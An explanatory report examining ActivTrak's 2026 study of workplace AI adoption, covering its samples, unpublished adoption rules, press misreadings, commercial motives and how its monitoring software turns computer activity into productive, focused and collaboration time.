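# How ActivTrak's 2026 before-and-after study measured workplace AI adoption

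## What ActivTrak studied and what it published

ActivTrak, a software company in Austin, Texas, sells activity-monitoring software, which records which applications and websites employees use on their work computers, for how long, and whether there is keyboard or mouse input. On 11 March 2026 the company published a report on these records from January 2023 to December 2025. As part of the report, ActivTrak compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before they started using AI tools with their activity in the 180 days after. Their time in email roughly doubled, their time in chat more than doubled, and their time did not fall in any category of work application. ActivTrak concluded that AI does not reduce workloads, and newspapers and magazines repeated the conclusion within days.

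Much of what employers know about AI and working time comes from asking people. ActivTrak records computer use instead, which Sarah Altemus (2026), in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, presented as an advantage over surveys and self-reported sentiment. Turning those records into a finding about AI requires choosing whom to include, when the "before" period ends and what to add up, but ActivTrak has published few of those choices.

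### The company and its research arm

ActivTrak's customers are employers. In its press release *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), the company reported having more than 9,500 customer organizations and named three investors: Elsewhere Partners, Sapphire Ventures and Francisco Partners. It prefers the term "workforce intelligence" for what it sells, although its website still has a page for employee activity monitoring.

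The Productivity Lab is ActivTrak's research and advisory division. Its staff analyse pooled, anonymized records from customers' computers and advise customers and consultancies on what to do about the results. Gabriela Mauch, ActivTrak's chief customer officer, heads the lab, and Altemus manages it.

The lab publishes a *State of the Workplace* report every year. The fifth, *The Amplified Workplace* (2026), covers companies in more than 23 industries, including finance, insurance, law and construction. A year earlier, ActivTrak (2025) compared AI users with non-users and found that users had workdays 8 minutes longer, with 17 more minutes of collaboration and 27 fewer minutes of focused time. Those differences could have existed before anyone used an AI tool, if people with long, busy days are more likely to take up AI. The 2026 study avoided this problem by following the same people before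 and after they adopted AI, though that method has other problems.

### Four data sets

For its report, ActivTrak (2026) used four data sets, labelled A to D. They differ greatly in size, and only one contains the 180-day comparison.

| Data set | Companies | People | Headline figures from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the main sample | 1,111 | 163,638 | 80% of employees use AI; workday down 2%; productive time up 5%; collaboration time up 34% |
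| B, the before-and-after subset | 376 | 10,584 | Email up 104%; chat and messaging up 145%; business management up 94% |
| C, a customer survey | 164 | Not published | 71% of respondents use or are piloting AI; 50% do not measure its impact |
| D, work location | 401 | 130,177 | Remote-only workers have the most productive time, 7 hours 1 minute a day |

The before-and-after subset has 10,584 people, about 6% as many as the main sample's 163,638, from about a third as many companies (own calculation). If 80% of the main sample used AI, the subset is about 8% of those roughly 131,000 users. This is a rough figure because the 80% describes 2025, while the main sample covers all three years. ActivTrak has not explained why these people qualified and the rest did not, or how it chose 1,111 companies from more than 9,500 customers.

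Most of the numbers near the top of the report and the press release are changes between calendar years in the main sample. The average workday, from the first recorded activity to the last, went from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. Productive time, spent in applications and sites classified as work-related, rose by 19 minutes to 6 hours 36 minutes a day. Collaboration time, spent in chat, messaging and meeting software, rose by 13 minutes, or 34%, to 52 minutes a day. These averages include heavy AI users, people who barely used AI and people who never did. The rise in collaboration therefore happened while AI was spreading through workplaces, but ActivTrak did not measure it as a change that followed adoption.

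The main sample also may not include the same people throughout. Its 443 million hours average about 2,700 per person, but three full years at roughly seven recorded hours a working day would be more than 5,000 (own calculation). So the average person probably appears for only about half of the period, and some of the difference between 2023 and 2025 may come from people and companies joining or leaving.

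### The before-and-after results

For the subset, ActivTrak published six results.

| Measure | Change after AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Time in email | +104% |
| Time in chat and messaging | +145% |
| Time in business management tools | +94% |
| Collaboration time | +5% |
| Range across every measured work category | +27% to +346% |
| Categories with a decrease | None |

A 104% increase means slightly more than twice the earlier time, and a 346% increase means nearly four and a half times. ActivTrak did not name the categories that rose by 346% and 27%. The 5% figure for collaboration time is below the bottom of the range, which is odd for a measure that includes chat.

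ActivTrak gave these changes only as percentages, without minutes, so their practical size is hard to judge. A 104% rise in email time adds about ten minutes a day for someone who started at ten minutes, but more than an hour and a half for someone who started at an hour and a half. The report gives daily minutes for productive time, collaboration and multitasking in the main sample, but none for email or business management in either group.

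"The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads," ActivTrak concluded from the table, adding that high-performing employees were adopting AI and doing more. Both statements go further than the published results. The table reports time spent in applications, which is not the same as the amount of work a person has to do. ActivTrak also published no measure of performance for the 10,584 people, before or after adoption.

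Another figure often appears alongside these six, but its origin is less clear. AI users' focused time (productive time in a single application without switching, and outside chat and meeting tools) fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day, while non-users' hardly changed. In the press release, this comes directly after the category increases, with the word "meanwhile", so a reader would naturally take it for another before-and-after result. But ActivTrak attached its footnote about the 376 companies and 10,584 users only to the category increases. The report lists no data set for the focus figure either, and ActivTrak's general rule there is that figures without a note come from the main sample.

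The mention of non-users supports the same conclusion. People who never adopted AI have no adoption date, so ActivTrak cannot have compared their 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after. It could have assigned them a substitute date or compared one year with another. The second seems more likely because most of the report compares years, but this is an inference, as ActivTrak has not published the calculation.

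The difference matters because, of these results, only the focus figure has a comparison group, made up of people who did not adopt AI in the same period. ActivTrak did not report whether these non-users were similar to the adopters. If the focus figure comes from the main sample, it does not support the increases in email and chat, which come from separate calculations on a much smaller group.

### What ActivTrak left unpublished

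The report has a glossary with definitions of focus time, burnout, hybrid work and some twenty other terms. "AI adoption" is not among them. On the design of the before-and-after comparison, ActivTrak published a single line: "Analysis compares users 180 days before and after AI adoption." The press release footnote repeats this with the sample sizes and adds nothing else. Someone who wanted to repeat the study, or to judge how far to trust it, would also need the following, none of which ActivTrak has published:

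- The rule for the adoption date. It could be the first recorded visit to ChatGPT, the start of regular use, or the day an employer bought licences.
- Who was eligible. With 180 days needed on each side, and records running from January 2023 to December 2025, the adoption dates must lie between the end of June 2023 and early July 2025 (own calculation). Did people have to keep using AI afterwards? Did ActivTrak drop those who changed jobs or went on long leave?
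- The full list of work categories and the applications in each. ActivTrak named three and wrote of "every measured work category". If AI tools themselves form a category, that category had to rise.
- The minutes behind the percentages.
- How it averaged time: over calendar days, working days, or only the days on which a person used the application, and then how it combined one person's change with another's.
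- Any comparison group for the category increases. Without one, nobody can tell how much email time would have grown over the same months anyway.
- Any margin of error, or any indication of spread, such as the share of people whose email time went down.

The method of averaging can change a result substantially. In a hypothetical team of two, one employee goes from 2 minutes of chat a day to 10, an increase of 400%, and the other stays at 60 minutes. Averaging the two percentage changes gives a rise of 200%. Adding up the minutes first gives a rise from 62 to 70, or 13%. Both methods are common, and both answers are arithmetically correct. ActivTrak's 145% could have come from either method, and it would mean something very different about the workplace in each case.

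ActivTrak also didn't publish how much the changes varied from person to person, which is nearly as big a problem. "No activity category decreased" describes group averages. It could be true if nearly everyone spent more time in email, or if a minority spent far more while many people spent less.

None of this shows that ActivTrak made a poor choice anywhere. The lab may have had a sensible rule for each of these points.

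### How the press described the design

The Wall Street Journal published its article, "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense.", on the day of the release. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, Cal Newport quoted two passages from it, neither of which includes a sample size. In the first, the Journal reported that AI users' time in email, messaging and chat applications "more than doubled" and that their use of business-management tools, "such as human-resources or accounting software", rose by 94%. In the second, it reported that focused work fell by 9% for AI users and barely changed for non-users.

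Newport, who wrote the book *Deep Work* and has long argued that office technology fragments attention, described an analysis of 164,000 workers at more than 1,000 employers. He praised its method because it "tracked individual AI users for 180 days before and after" they began using AI. His description combined two of the report's data sets. The 164,000 workers were the main sample, but ActivTrak did the before-and-after tracking on a group about one-fifteenth that size.

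Other articles also linked the 164,000-worker figure to the before-and-after comparison. In *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, Landymore wrote in Futurism that ActivTrak had examined more than 164,000 workers 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog's *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* describes a comparison of 164,000 employees covering six months on each side. Jonathan Small (2026), in Entrepreneur, did not mention the 180 days but also attributed the email and chat figures to an analysis of 164,000 workers.

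This reading cannot be right because, by ActivTrak's own numbers, a fifth of employees did not use AI even in 2025, so they have no period after adoption.

All four of these writers cite the Journal, so the mistake may have spread from there, or each may have made it separately. It was an easy mistake to make from the press release, because ActivTrak put the 163,638 employees in the opening paragraph and the 27% to 346% range three paragraphs further down, with no mention there of a smaller group. The number 10,584 appears only in the footnote, below the standard description of the company. The release is also inconsistent about the result, reporting that activity rose in "nearly every category measured" in one paragraph and in "every measured work category" in the list below it. The company was more careful elsewhere, as Altemus gave the figure of 10,584 in her article, and so did ActivTrak's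 *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), its blog summary of the report.

In the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, Burleigh (2026) correctly attributed the 180-day comparison to 10,584 users. She also wrote that time had risen across "every job responsibility", but ActivTrak had totalled time in categories of applications and sites. A job responsibility such as settling an insurance claim may involve email, a phone call, a spreadsheet and a conversation in the corridor, and ActivTrak published nothing about how long such tasks took.

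The report contains two separate 9% falls in focus measures. AI users' daily focused time fell by 9%, and so did the length of an average focused session across the whole main sample, from 14 minutes 23 seconds in 2023 to 13 minutes 7 seconds in 2025. Burleigh used the session figure, together with a 2% fall in focused hours in the same sample, as evidence of what employees had sacrificed after adopting AI, but neither of those figures separates AI adopters from non-adopters.

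All this made the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of these accounts would leave a reader believing that ActivTrak had watched 164,000 people take up AI. How ActivTrak selected the 10,584 people in the subset matters more than their number, which is plenty for estimating an average. Readers who aren't told about the subset have no reason to ask how it was chosen.

### ActivTrak's commercial interest

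ActivTrak collected the records, chose the sample, did the analysis and published the results, and it sells the kind of measurement that it recommends in the report. The report uses the name "AI Measurement Gap" for the difference between how widely organizations have adopted AI and how well they can measure its effect on their workforce. It calls closing this gap the central leadership challenge of 2026. The evidence for the gap includes the customer survey, in which half of the respondents did not measure AI's impact. As existing ActivTrak customers, those respondents were a natural market for an additional product.

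Four weeks later, on 8 April 2026, ActivTrak (2026) announced AI Insights, an add-on that tracks which AI tools employees use and links that use to changes in productivity and capacity. The announcement cited the March report's finding that the average number of AI tools per organization grew from two in 2023 to seven in 2025, then said that most organizations cannot tell whether the investment is paying off. ActivTrak planned early access for May and a general launch for the summer, and by late October the company's website listed AI Insights in its product menu. Altemus's article similarly moves from the email and chat increases to the difficulty of measuring AI's impact, then to a dashboard due in mid-2026 and an invitation to open a free account.

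ActivTrak's sales material partly conflicts with its research. In March ActivTrak wrote that "there is no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time". In April it advertised AI Insights as revealing where AI "frees up time for more strategic activities". Both could be true, since AI might save time in some teams but not on average, but a customer who accepted the March finding would not expect AI Insights to show much time saved.

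ActivTrak publicizes good news about AI as well as bad. In mid-2026, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) reported on 120,620 users and found that the people who used AI most intensively had a shorter average workday than those one stage below them, 6 hours 46 minutes against 7 hours 5 minutes. Altemus wrote in a heading that deep integration "drives shorter workdays". At the end of October, the company announced *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (ActivTrak, 2026). According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, that study covered more than 9,100 employees and put the active workday at 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for heavy users.

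Managers have a reason to buy monitoring whether they read that AI lengthens the workday or that it shortens the day for people who use it well. ActivTrak benefits mainly from employers believing that AI is changing work a great deal and that they cannot see how. Large percentages encourage that belief more than small ones, whether they show increases or decreases, which is a reason to want the 104% and 145% figures in minutes as well.

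## How the software turns computer use into hours

The hours in ActivTrak's report began as short log entries on employees' computers. To count an entry as productive time or time in email, the software applies rules to determine whose time it was, whether the person was still at the computer, and what kind of application was in use. ActivTrak explains these rules in online help pages from 2025 and 2026, but the report covers 2023 to 2025, so some defaults may have been different when the software collected the data. Employers can also change many of the rules, and ActivTrak has not published the settings at the companies it studied.

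### From an open window to a log entry

ActivTrak's customers install a program called the agent on each employee's computer. The agent tracks the active window, the one that receives typing and clicks. According to ActivTrak, it collects the file name of the program in that window, when the person started using it and for how long, plus the window title and full web address on some plans. It detects key presses and mouse movement, but it does not use the camera or log which keys the person pressed.

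Suppose an employee opens Outlook at 9:00 and switches to Excel at 9:06. The switch ends the Outlook entry at 360 seconds and starts one for Excel. The software counts time only for the active window, so it counts none for a report open on a second monitor while the employee types notes about it in another program (own example).

The agent sends its entries to ActivTrak's servers, which match them to people, remove duplicates and sort the activities into categories. Each login on each device can have its own agent number, so one person may have several. If someone uses the same username and network domain everywhere, the software combines the records automatically. Otherwise an administrator has to merge them by hand.

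After a merge, overlapping time on two devices counts only once. ActivTrak introduced this correction in June 2024 and also applied it to older data. ActivTrak's *Cross-Device Active Window Tracking* gives the example of an hour of simultaneous work on a desktop computer and a remote server, which counts as 60 minutes instead of 120.

Without a merge, the overlap still counts twice, and one employee can look like two people. Because the study requires 180 days of records on each side of a date, someone whose username changed halfway through might drop out of it, or might seem to have started work on the day of the change (own inference).

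### When there is no keyboard or mouse input

The software records active time until two minutes pass without input. It then switches to passive time, which still counts as time in the application. After five minutes without input, it switches to inactive time and stops adding to the application's total until the next input. In ActivTrak's *Glossary*, someone who leaves the desk for 15 minutes gets two minutes of active time, three of passive time and ten of inactive time. The software assigns the first five minutes to whatever application was in front, because it cannot detect what the person is doing.

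ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time* gives a different calculation. With the same two settings, five passive minutes follow the two active ones, and the count stops after seven minutes. ActivTrak's explanations of breaks and offline meetings both fit the version with five passive minutes, so the examples below use it.

Passive time is supposed to give credit for reading, watching and listening, but the default allows very little of it. Someone who listens to an hour-long video call without touching the computer gets credit for five minutes. Someone reading a long document gets credit for the whole time if they scroll every few minutes, but for only five minutes if they never scroll. ActivTrak's guide to measuring the workday describes a typical morning that includes 45 minutes of passive time on a team call. At the default settings, each stretch without touching the computer produces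 at most three passive minutes, so the employee would need fifteen such stretches to reach 45 minutes (own calculation).

Employers can change both timers. According to ActivTrak's *Account Configuration Page*, passive time can start after one to ten minutes. The stop setting can range from zero to 30 minutes, or the employer can remove the limit. Setting it to zero excludes passive time. ActivTrak recommends a stop setting of five to ten minutes because most passive episodes last less than ten. A new setting applies only to activity recorded after the change.

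ActivTrak also limits how much active time a single activity can add without a switch or a break. The default limit is 60 minutes, and employers can set it anywhere from 30 to 120 minutes or turn it off. ActivTrak added the limit partly because of mouse jigglers, which are devices or programs that imitate mouse movement so that an employee seems to be working. In the example in ActivTrak's *Release Notes*, the limit reduces 8 hours and 22 minutes of jiggling to one hour of active time.

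The release note has no date, and the limit does not apply to earlier records. If ActivTrak introduced the limit between 2023 and 2025, the early part of the report's data could contain long false sessions that are absent from the later part (own inference). The limit could also undercount real work. ActivTrak's glossary gives an example of focused time in which an analyst spends two uninterrupted hours on a financial model in Excel. Under the default limit, the software would record only one of those hours unless a pause or a new window split the session into separate entries.

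### Category and productivity status

Every application or site can have two labels, a category and a productivity status. The category describes the kind of tool, such as email, chat and messaging, or project management. The status is productive, unproductive or undefined, and a new tool starts as undefined if nobody has classified it. ActivTrak uses the category to calculate email time and the status to calculate productive time.

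According to ActivTrak's *Activity Classification*, the company's automatic system labels more than 90% of activity, measured by duration, using anonymized data from other customers. An employer's administrators can override the label for one tool, write a rule for a family of web addresses, or give the same tool different labels in different groups. A social media site might be labeled productive for marketing managers and unproductive for engineers. A manager who moved from the marketing group to the engineering group would then have less time recorded as productive, even with the same habits (own example).

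When an administrator labels a tool, the label applies to past as well as future use, so January's recorded productive hours can change in June. Administrators can also put a tool in a category called Ignore, which removes its time from the totals as though the employee had been offline. That time then appears only in ActivTrak's *Activity Log*, which records every entry.

A tool's label also applies to past use, so relabelling a tool should not by itself create a difference between someone's 180 days before adopting AI and the 180 days after. Switching tools could create one. In a hypothetical case, if a team moved its conversations from an uncategorized program to Slack, its recorded time in chat and messaging would rise even if people chatted no more than before. ActivTrak has not published whether the study used each employer's own labels or one standard set.

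### How the hours add up

Three sums connect the main measures:

- Screen time = productive time + unproductive time + undefined time
- Productive time = focused time + collaboration time + multitasking time
- Work time = productive time + offline meetings

Every part of screen time includes both passive and active minutes. ActivTrak's glossary defines focused, collaboration and multitasking time each as productive time minus the other two, so the software needs further rules to separate them.

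Collaboration time is the simplest to measure because it is based on the category label. Chat and meeting tools count by default, and employers can add other categories. Email is not included by default, so an hour spent answering messages in one inbox normally counts as focused time.

The software measures multitasking by detecting what ActivTrak calls attention shifts. According to ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary*, an attention shift occurs when someone uses more than a set number of productive applications or sites within a minute. The default is two, and ActivTrak gives the example of someone going from email to PowerPoint to Slack. Opening several documents in quick succession can also trigger a shift. For the next three minutes, time in productive applications counts as multitasking, with a maximum of 60 seconds for the last activity. Chat and meetings still count as collaboration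 during those minutes.

Focused time is the rest of productive time. If an attention shift requires three applications, someone could alternate between two every 20 seconds all morning and still count as focused. ActivTrak's *Insights Configuration* describes the setting slightly differently, as the number of applications that will trigger a shift, which could mean that two are enough. Many people work by switching between two windows, so this difference could move a lot of time between focus and multitasking.

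In *Part 3* of a guide to the report's benchmarks, Altemus put the main sample's multitasking in 2025 at 1 hour 33 minutes a day and its collaboration at 52 minutes, or 13% of productive time. Subtracting both from the 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time leaves about 4 hours 11 minutes of focused time (own calculation), an unknown part of which was email.

The company introduced these three types of time in *The Science of Tracking Productive Time Across Your Team*, which advised managers to compare people only with others in similar roles and warned them against treating focused time as better than the other two.

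### Calendar links and offline meetings

The agent cannot detect phone calls or in-person meetings, as ActivTrak acknowledges in its *Setup Guide* for the Outlook calendar link. In the company's announcement of its calendar integration, Javier Aldrete, its senior vice president of product, called offline meetings "a significant blind spot."

On plans that include calendar integration, the software checks an employee's Outlook or Google calendar for meetings that took place while the computer was inactive. According to ActivTrak's *Offline Meetings*, an event counts as a meeting if the employee has not declined it, at least two participants have not declined, and it lasts no more than eight hours. Employers can change the minimum number of people and the maximum length. If someone announces a holiday by sending a calendar invitation and colleagues accept it, the software can count the holiday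 as a meeting.

Computer activity takes precedence over the calendar, so if someone joins an hour-long video call and only listens, the software records about five minutes of computer activity. It counts the other 55 as an offline meeting, even though the employee attended on the computer.

Offline meetings count towards work time but not towards productive time or collaboration time. At the default settings, ActivTrak's average collaboration time would leave out most silent listening, with or without a calendar link (own inference). Unscheduled phone calls have no calendar event, so they are missing from both work time and collaboration time.

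### A worked day

The following four-hour day is a hypothetical example. It assumes the default five-minute limit and no calendar link. Email, meeting software, chat, the document reader and the spreadsheet are all classified as productive, and the employee uses the keyboard or mouse regularly except during the pauses described in the table.

| What the employee did | Actual minutes | What the software records |
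|---|---|---|
| Wrote and answered email | 50 | 50 focused |
| Joined a video call, presented for 20 minutes, then listened without touching the computer | 60 | 25 collaboration, 35 inactive |
| Read a document without scrolling | 20 | 5 focused, 15 inactive |
| Clicked back to email, then took an unscheduled call on a mobile phone | 20 | 5 focused, as email; 15 inactive |
| Tried a new project-planning site that nobody had classified | 25 | 25 undefined |
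| Read a news site | 20 | 20 unproductive |
| Switched rapidly between chat and a spreadsheet | 45 | 15 collaboration in chat; 30 focused in the spreadsheet |

The record contains 2 hours 10 minutes of productive time: 90 minutes of focused time and 40 of collaboration. Time on the news and planning sites brings the total screen time to 2 hours 55 minutes. The remaining 65 minutes count as inactive, although the employee worked throughout. If two applications are enough for an attention shift, the 30 minutes in the spreadsheet count as multitasking and focused time falls to an hour.

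Email gets 55 minutes instead of 50 because the email window was still open during the first five minutes of the phone call, so the software counted those minutes as email. If the calendar were linked and had a qualifying invitation, the software would count the 35 silent minutes of the video call as an offline meeting. Work time would then be 2 hours 45 minutes, but productive time would stay the same.

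If the employee does the same things but an administrator classifies the planning site as productive, productive time rises from 130 minutes to 155, or by 19%, and screen time does not change. If the administrator puts the site in the Ignore category instead, screen time falls to 150 minutes.

### The same day under different settings

Other monitoring products have different rules for silence. In Teramind's *Productivity Metrics FAQ*, idle time starts after ten minutes without input by default, so 15 silent minutes become ten active minutes and five idle ones. Teramind includes idle time in productive time, but it also offers a measure that leaves it out. Applied to the invented day, with the screen unlocked throughout, the rules give these results (own calculations):

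| Product and setting | Productive time |
|---|---|
| ActivTrak, passive time excluded | 2 h 1 min |
| ActivTrak, default limit of five minutes | 2 h 10 min |
| Teramind, default threshold, idle time excluded | 2 h 25 min |
| Teramind, default threshold, idle time included | 3 h 15 min |
| ActivTrak, no limit on passive time | 3 h 15 min |

The same behaviour can count as anywhere from two to three and a quarter hours of productive time, depending on the rule. With no limit on passive time, the whole phone call counts as email, which raises email to 70 minutes. Insightful, another monitoring product, can count an employee as active for as long as it detects a call using the microphone or camera, so a silent participant could get credit for the entire meeting.

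Settings also affect how ActivTrak turns totals into daily averages. By default, a day counts as active only if someone records a minimum number of productive hours, usually two. The invented day exceeds that minimum by ten minutes. In an example from ActivTrak, an employee records 40 productive hours across seven days. With a five-hour minimum, only three of those days count, so the 40 hours are divided by three and the average becomes 13.3 hours a day. Employers can use work schedules instead, and those who connect their human resources system get averages based on scheduled workdays and approved leave. Changing the minimum also alters past averages, unlike changing the timers.

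A change in the rule for counting time distorts a comparison of one person with themselves more than a constant rule does, because a constant rule applies to both periods. If an employer removed the limit on passive time around the time its staff adopted AI, their recorded time in email, documents and meetings could rise with no change in what they did. ActivTrak has not said publicly whether it checked for such changes at the companies in the before-and-after subset.

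Small changes in behaviour can also greatly change the recorded time. If the employee in the invented day had moved the mouse every four minutes while listening to the video call, the software would have recorded all 60 minutes of it instead of 25. Collaboration time for the day would have risen from 40 minutes to 75, an increase of 88%, with the same meetings and chat (own calculation).

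## What counted as adopting AI

ActivTrak has not published how it set the adoption date, which divides each person's "before" from their "after". Adoption can mean at least four things:

- The employer buys an AI tool.
- The employee's first use of AI appears in the records.
- The employee starts using AI regularly.
- AI changes how the employee works.

First use, employer licensing, regular use and reorganized work can happen more than a year apart. Suppose an accountant first opens ChatGPT in March 2024. Her employer buys licences in September, she begins using AI on most days in January 2025, and her team reorganizes its monthly reporting around it in June (own example). If March is the adoption date, the 180 days after it end at about the time the licences arrive. If January is the date, the 180 days before it include occasional AI use. If June is the date, the 180 days before it consist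 mostly of regular use. The same records could therefore give different results depending on which date counts as adoption.

The four meanings also describe very different numbers of people. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the polling company's surveys of American employees. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, 53% used it at work at least a few times a year, and 32% used it at least a few times a week. In May, 14% of employees at organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, which is about 7% of all employees (own calculation).

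ActivTrak uses the word "adoption" in several ways. In the March report, ActivTrak applied it to employers, writing that more than 95% of organizations had adopted AI to some degree by early 2025, and to use, writing that adoption had reached 80% of employees. ActivTrak's *Work intelligence glossary* defines AI adoption as a three-stage process ending in "full-blown transformation". Such a process can take years and has no single date.

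Outside writers have had to guess where ActivTrak drew the line between before and after adoption. Newport took it to be when individuals began using AI tools, while ForkLog described it as the introduction of the tools, which could mean a company-wide launch. First recorded use seems the most likely rule, because ActivTrak could detect it automatically for everyone, whereas employers would have to supply purchase dates. But ActivTrak could calculate the start of regular use just as easily, so this is only an inference.

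### How ActivTrak detects AI

Standalone AI, such as ChatGPT, has its own application or website, so it appears in the activity record like any other tool. Embedded AI, such as Copilot in Word, is a feature inside another program. It is harder to detect because the active window is still Word.

For standalone AI, the current rules are on ActivTrak's help page for AI Insights, an add-on launched after the March report. Its dashboards count a tool as AI if the tool is marked productive and belongs to the category "AI Tools & Assistants" or another category the employer has selected. If an employer marks ChatGPT unproductive to discourage its use, time spent in it does not make an employee an AI user. A separate compliance dashboard covers unapproved tools. ActivTrak has not published whether the March study used the same rules.

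ActivTrak (2023) announced automatic classification of AI tools, with more than 90% accuracy, on 14 November 2023. The study's records begin ten months earlier. ActivTrak's labels also apply to past use, so it could have identified the earlier visits retroactively, but it has not said whether it did. If it didn't, some people's "first use" might be dated to the day the software began recognizing their chatbot (own inference).

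Measurement of embedded AI came much later. In release notes dated 29 May 2026, ActivTrak (2026) still listed measurement of Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Google Workspace as "coming soon". A second set of notes with the same date is less clear, because there ActivTrak included embedded AI among the signals for classifying users and did not list it as a future feature.

According to Releasebot's *ActivTrak Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own notices, embedded detection went live on 12 November 2026. This makes the company's May statement that it was "coming soon" more credible. The feature works only on Windows and requires a new version of the agent, a browser extension and a website on ActivTrak's list. ActivTrak gave the example of a team that drafts with Gemini inside Google Docs and "didn't show up as AI users before".

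The March study therefore probably missed AI inside office programs (own inference). ActivTrak could hardly have recovered this use later, because the older agent recorded only that a program or page was open. The gap could be large, because people can use AI to write and edit without leaving Word or Google Docs. Writing and editing was the most common use of AI at work in mid-2026, reported by 51% of AI users, according to Kemp's (2026) Gallup article *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

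Missing embedded AI also inflates the time recorded in other categories. If an employee asks Copilot in Outlook to summarize a long exchange and reads the summary there, the software counts those minutes as email. Some of the extra email time after adoption could therefore be time spent using AI (own inference).

The software has even less information about whether AI changed anyone's work. AI Insights sorts users into stages, and ActivTrak describes people in stage 3 as having AI "embedded in workflows and decision-making". But it assigns the stages by how often people use AI, what share of their productive time they spend on it, how many sessions they have a day, and whether they mostly use standalone or embedded AI. Someone who opens a chatbot for ten seconds every workday qualifies for stage 2, "task execution" (own reading of the thresholds). ActivTrak plans to let customers collect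 and classify employees' prompts from December 2026, which would show more about what people use AI for. It had announced no such feature when it published the March report.

### Four difficult cases

The table applies three possible rules to four hypothetical employees. It leaves out the fourth meaning, a change in how someone works, because the activity record cannot show when that change happened.

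| Employee | Employer's purchase | First recorded use | Regular recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT on a phone for a year, then on a work computer | Day of purchase | First visit on the work computer | When visits there become frequent |
| Used AI before monitoring began | Day of purchase, possibly before the records start | First AI entry in the records | First frequent use in the records |
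| Opened a chatbot once | Day of purchase | Day of that visit | No date |
| Uses AI features in an office suite and no other AI | Day the features arrived | No date | No date |

ActivTrak's agent records only the work computer, so it can't detect the phone user's AI use throughout the "before" period. If AI had already changed how much email this person wrote, the comparison would miss that change and measure only the effect of moving from a phone to a computer, a move the person perhaps made because the employer had just lifted a ban.

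If the adoption date is the first recorded use of AI, requiring 180 days of earlier records would exclude many people who used AI before monitoring began. Regular users would open an AI tool within days of the monitoring agent's installation, so they wouldn't have 180 days of records before that date. Occasional users could still be included. For example, someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2023, joined a monitored company in January 2024 and didn't open ChatGPT again until that August would look like a beginner. If the adoption date is instead based on the employer's purchase, even people who already used AI daily could be included.

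Someone who opened a chatbot once could have an "after" period of 180 days with almost no AI use. Any change in their email over those months is unlikely to come from that one visit. ActivTrak reported that 9% of AI users in the main sample "used it once", but elsewhere in the report described them as using AI in only one month, which could mean one visit or four weeks of daily use.

Unless ActivTrak required people to keep using AI, many adopters may have stopped or paused during the 180 days. In the main sample, an average of 92% of one month's AI users used it again the next month. If everyone had the same 92% chance each month, about 61% would use AI in each of the next six months (own calculation).

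An employee who uses only the AI in an office suite might never get an adoption date from recorded use, however much work that AI does. If the employee visits ChatGPT a year later, that visit becomes the adoption date. Until then, the employee counts as a non-user, and ActivTrak could have included them as one when it compared the focused time of AI users and non-users.

Most of these errors mix periods with AI and periods without it, which would usually make a real effect look smaller, so they do not explain why email time doubled. But an adoption date could coincide with something else that increases email, such as a new job or a company-wide software launch, and the rule for setting the date affects how often that happens.

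### Why the adoption rate is 80% in one study and 43% in another

In the March report, ActivTrak described AI use among employees as "up 52%". This is a relative increase. The share of employees using AI rose 27 percentage points, from 53% in 2023 to 80% in 2025. These rounded shares give an increase of about 51%, so ActivTrak presumably calculated its 52% from unrounded figures. Altemus gave the 2023 share as 52% instead of 53%, which makes it easy to confuse with the 52% increase.

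In March, ActivTrak called AI adoption "near universal". A few months later, it published a much lower rate from a study of 120,620 employees that ran from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Heidi Farris (2026), wrote in *ActivTrak CEO*, an article for Fortune, that AI users "remain a minority at 43%".

| Group and period | What counted as using AI | Share |
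|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak main sample, 2025 | Use of AI tools; minimum use not published | 80% |
| ActivTrak cohort, second quarter of 2026 | Any recorded AI activity | 43% |
| ActivTrak cohort, second quarter of 2026 | Stage 2 or 3 | 16% |
| Gallup, all US employees, late 2025 | At least a few times a year | 51% |
| Gallup, US employees in remote-capable jobs, late 2025 | At least a few times a year | 66% |
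| Gallup, US employees in remote-capable jobs, late 2025 | At least a few times a week | 40% |
| Gallup, US employees in remote-capable jobs, late 2025 | Daily | 19% |

One likely reason the 43% is so much lower than the 80% is that it covers a shorter period. AI use did not fall by half in a few months. ActivTrak's glossary for the add-on currently defines an AI user as anyone with any AI activity during the selected period, "regardless of depth". Over a year, this includes people who opened a chatbot in February and never again. The 43% covers only the second quarter of 2026. The user numbers Altemus published for the three stages in that quarter add up to 51,423, or 43% of the cohort (own calculation). The 80% probably covers all of 2025, but ActivTrak has not confirmed this.

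The length of the period probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Altemus reported that 82.2% of one quarter's AI users were still using it in the next. If 43% of employees use AI in each quarter, about 8% of all employees stop between quarters and the same number start. Even if none of those who start had used AI earlier in the year, only about 66% of employees use it at some point in the year (own calculation). The rest of the difference could come from the people included or from a stricter list of AI tools. More people may also have given up AI in 2025 than in 2026.

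The 80% may also include many very brief visits. In the March report, ChatGPT had the most hours of any AI tool, 27 times as many as Cursor, a coding program in second place. Microsoft had the most users. If they all used one product, such as Copilot, their total hours in it were no higher than the total for Cursor, so the average Microsoft user spent less than one twenty-seventh as long as the average ChatGPT user (own calculation). Some may have clicked on Copilot by accident, and if the adoption date is the first recorded use, an accidental click could set it.

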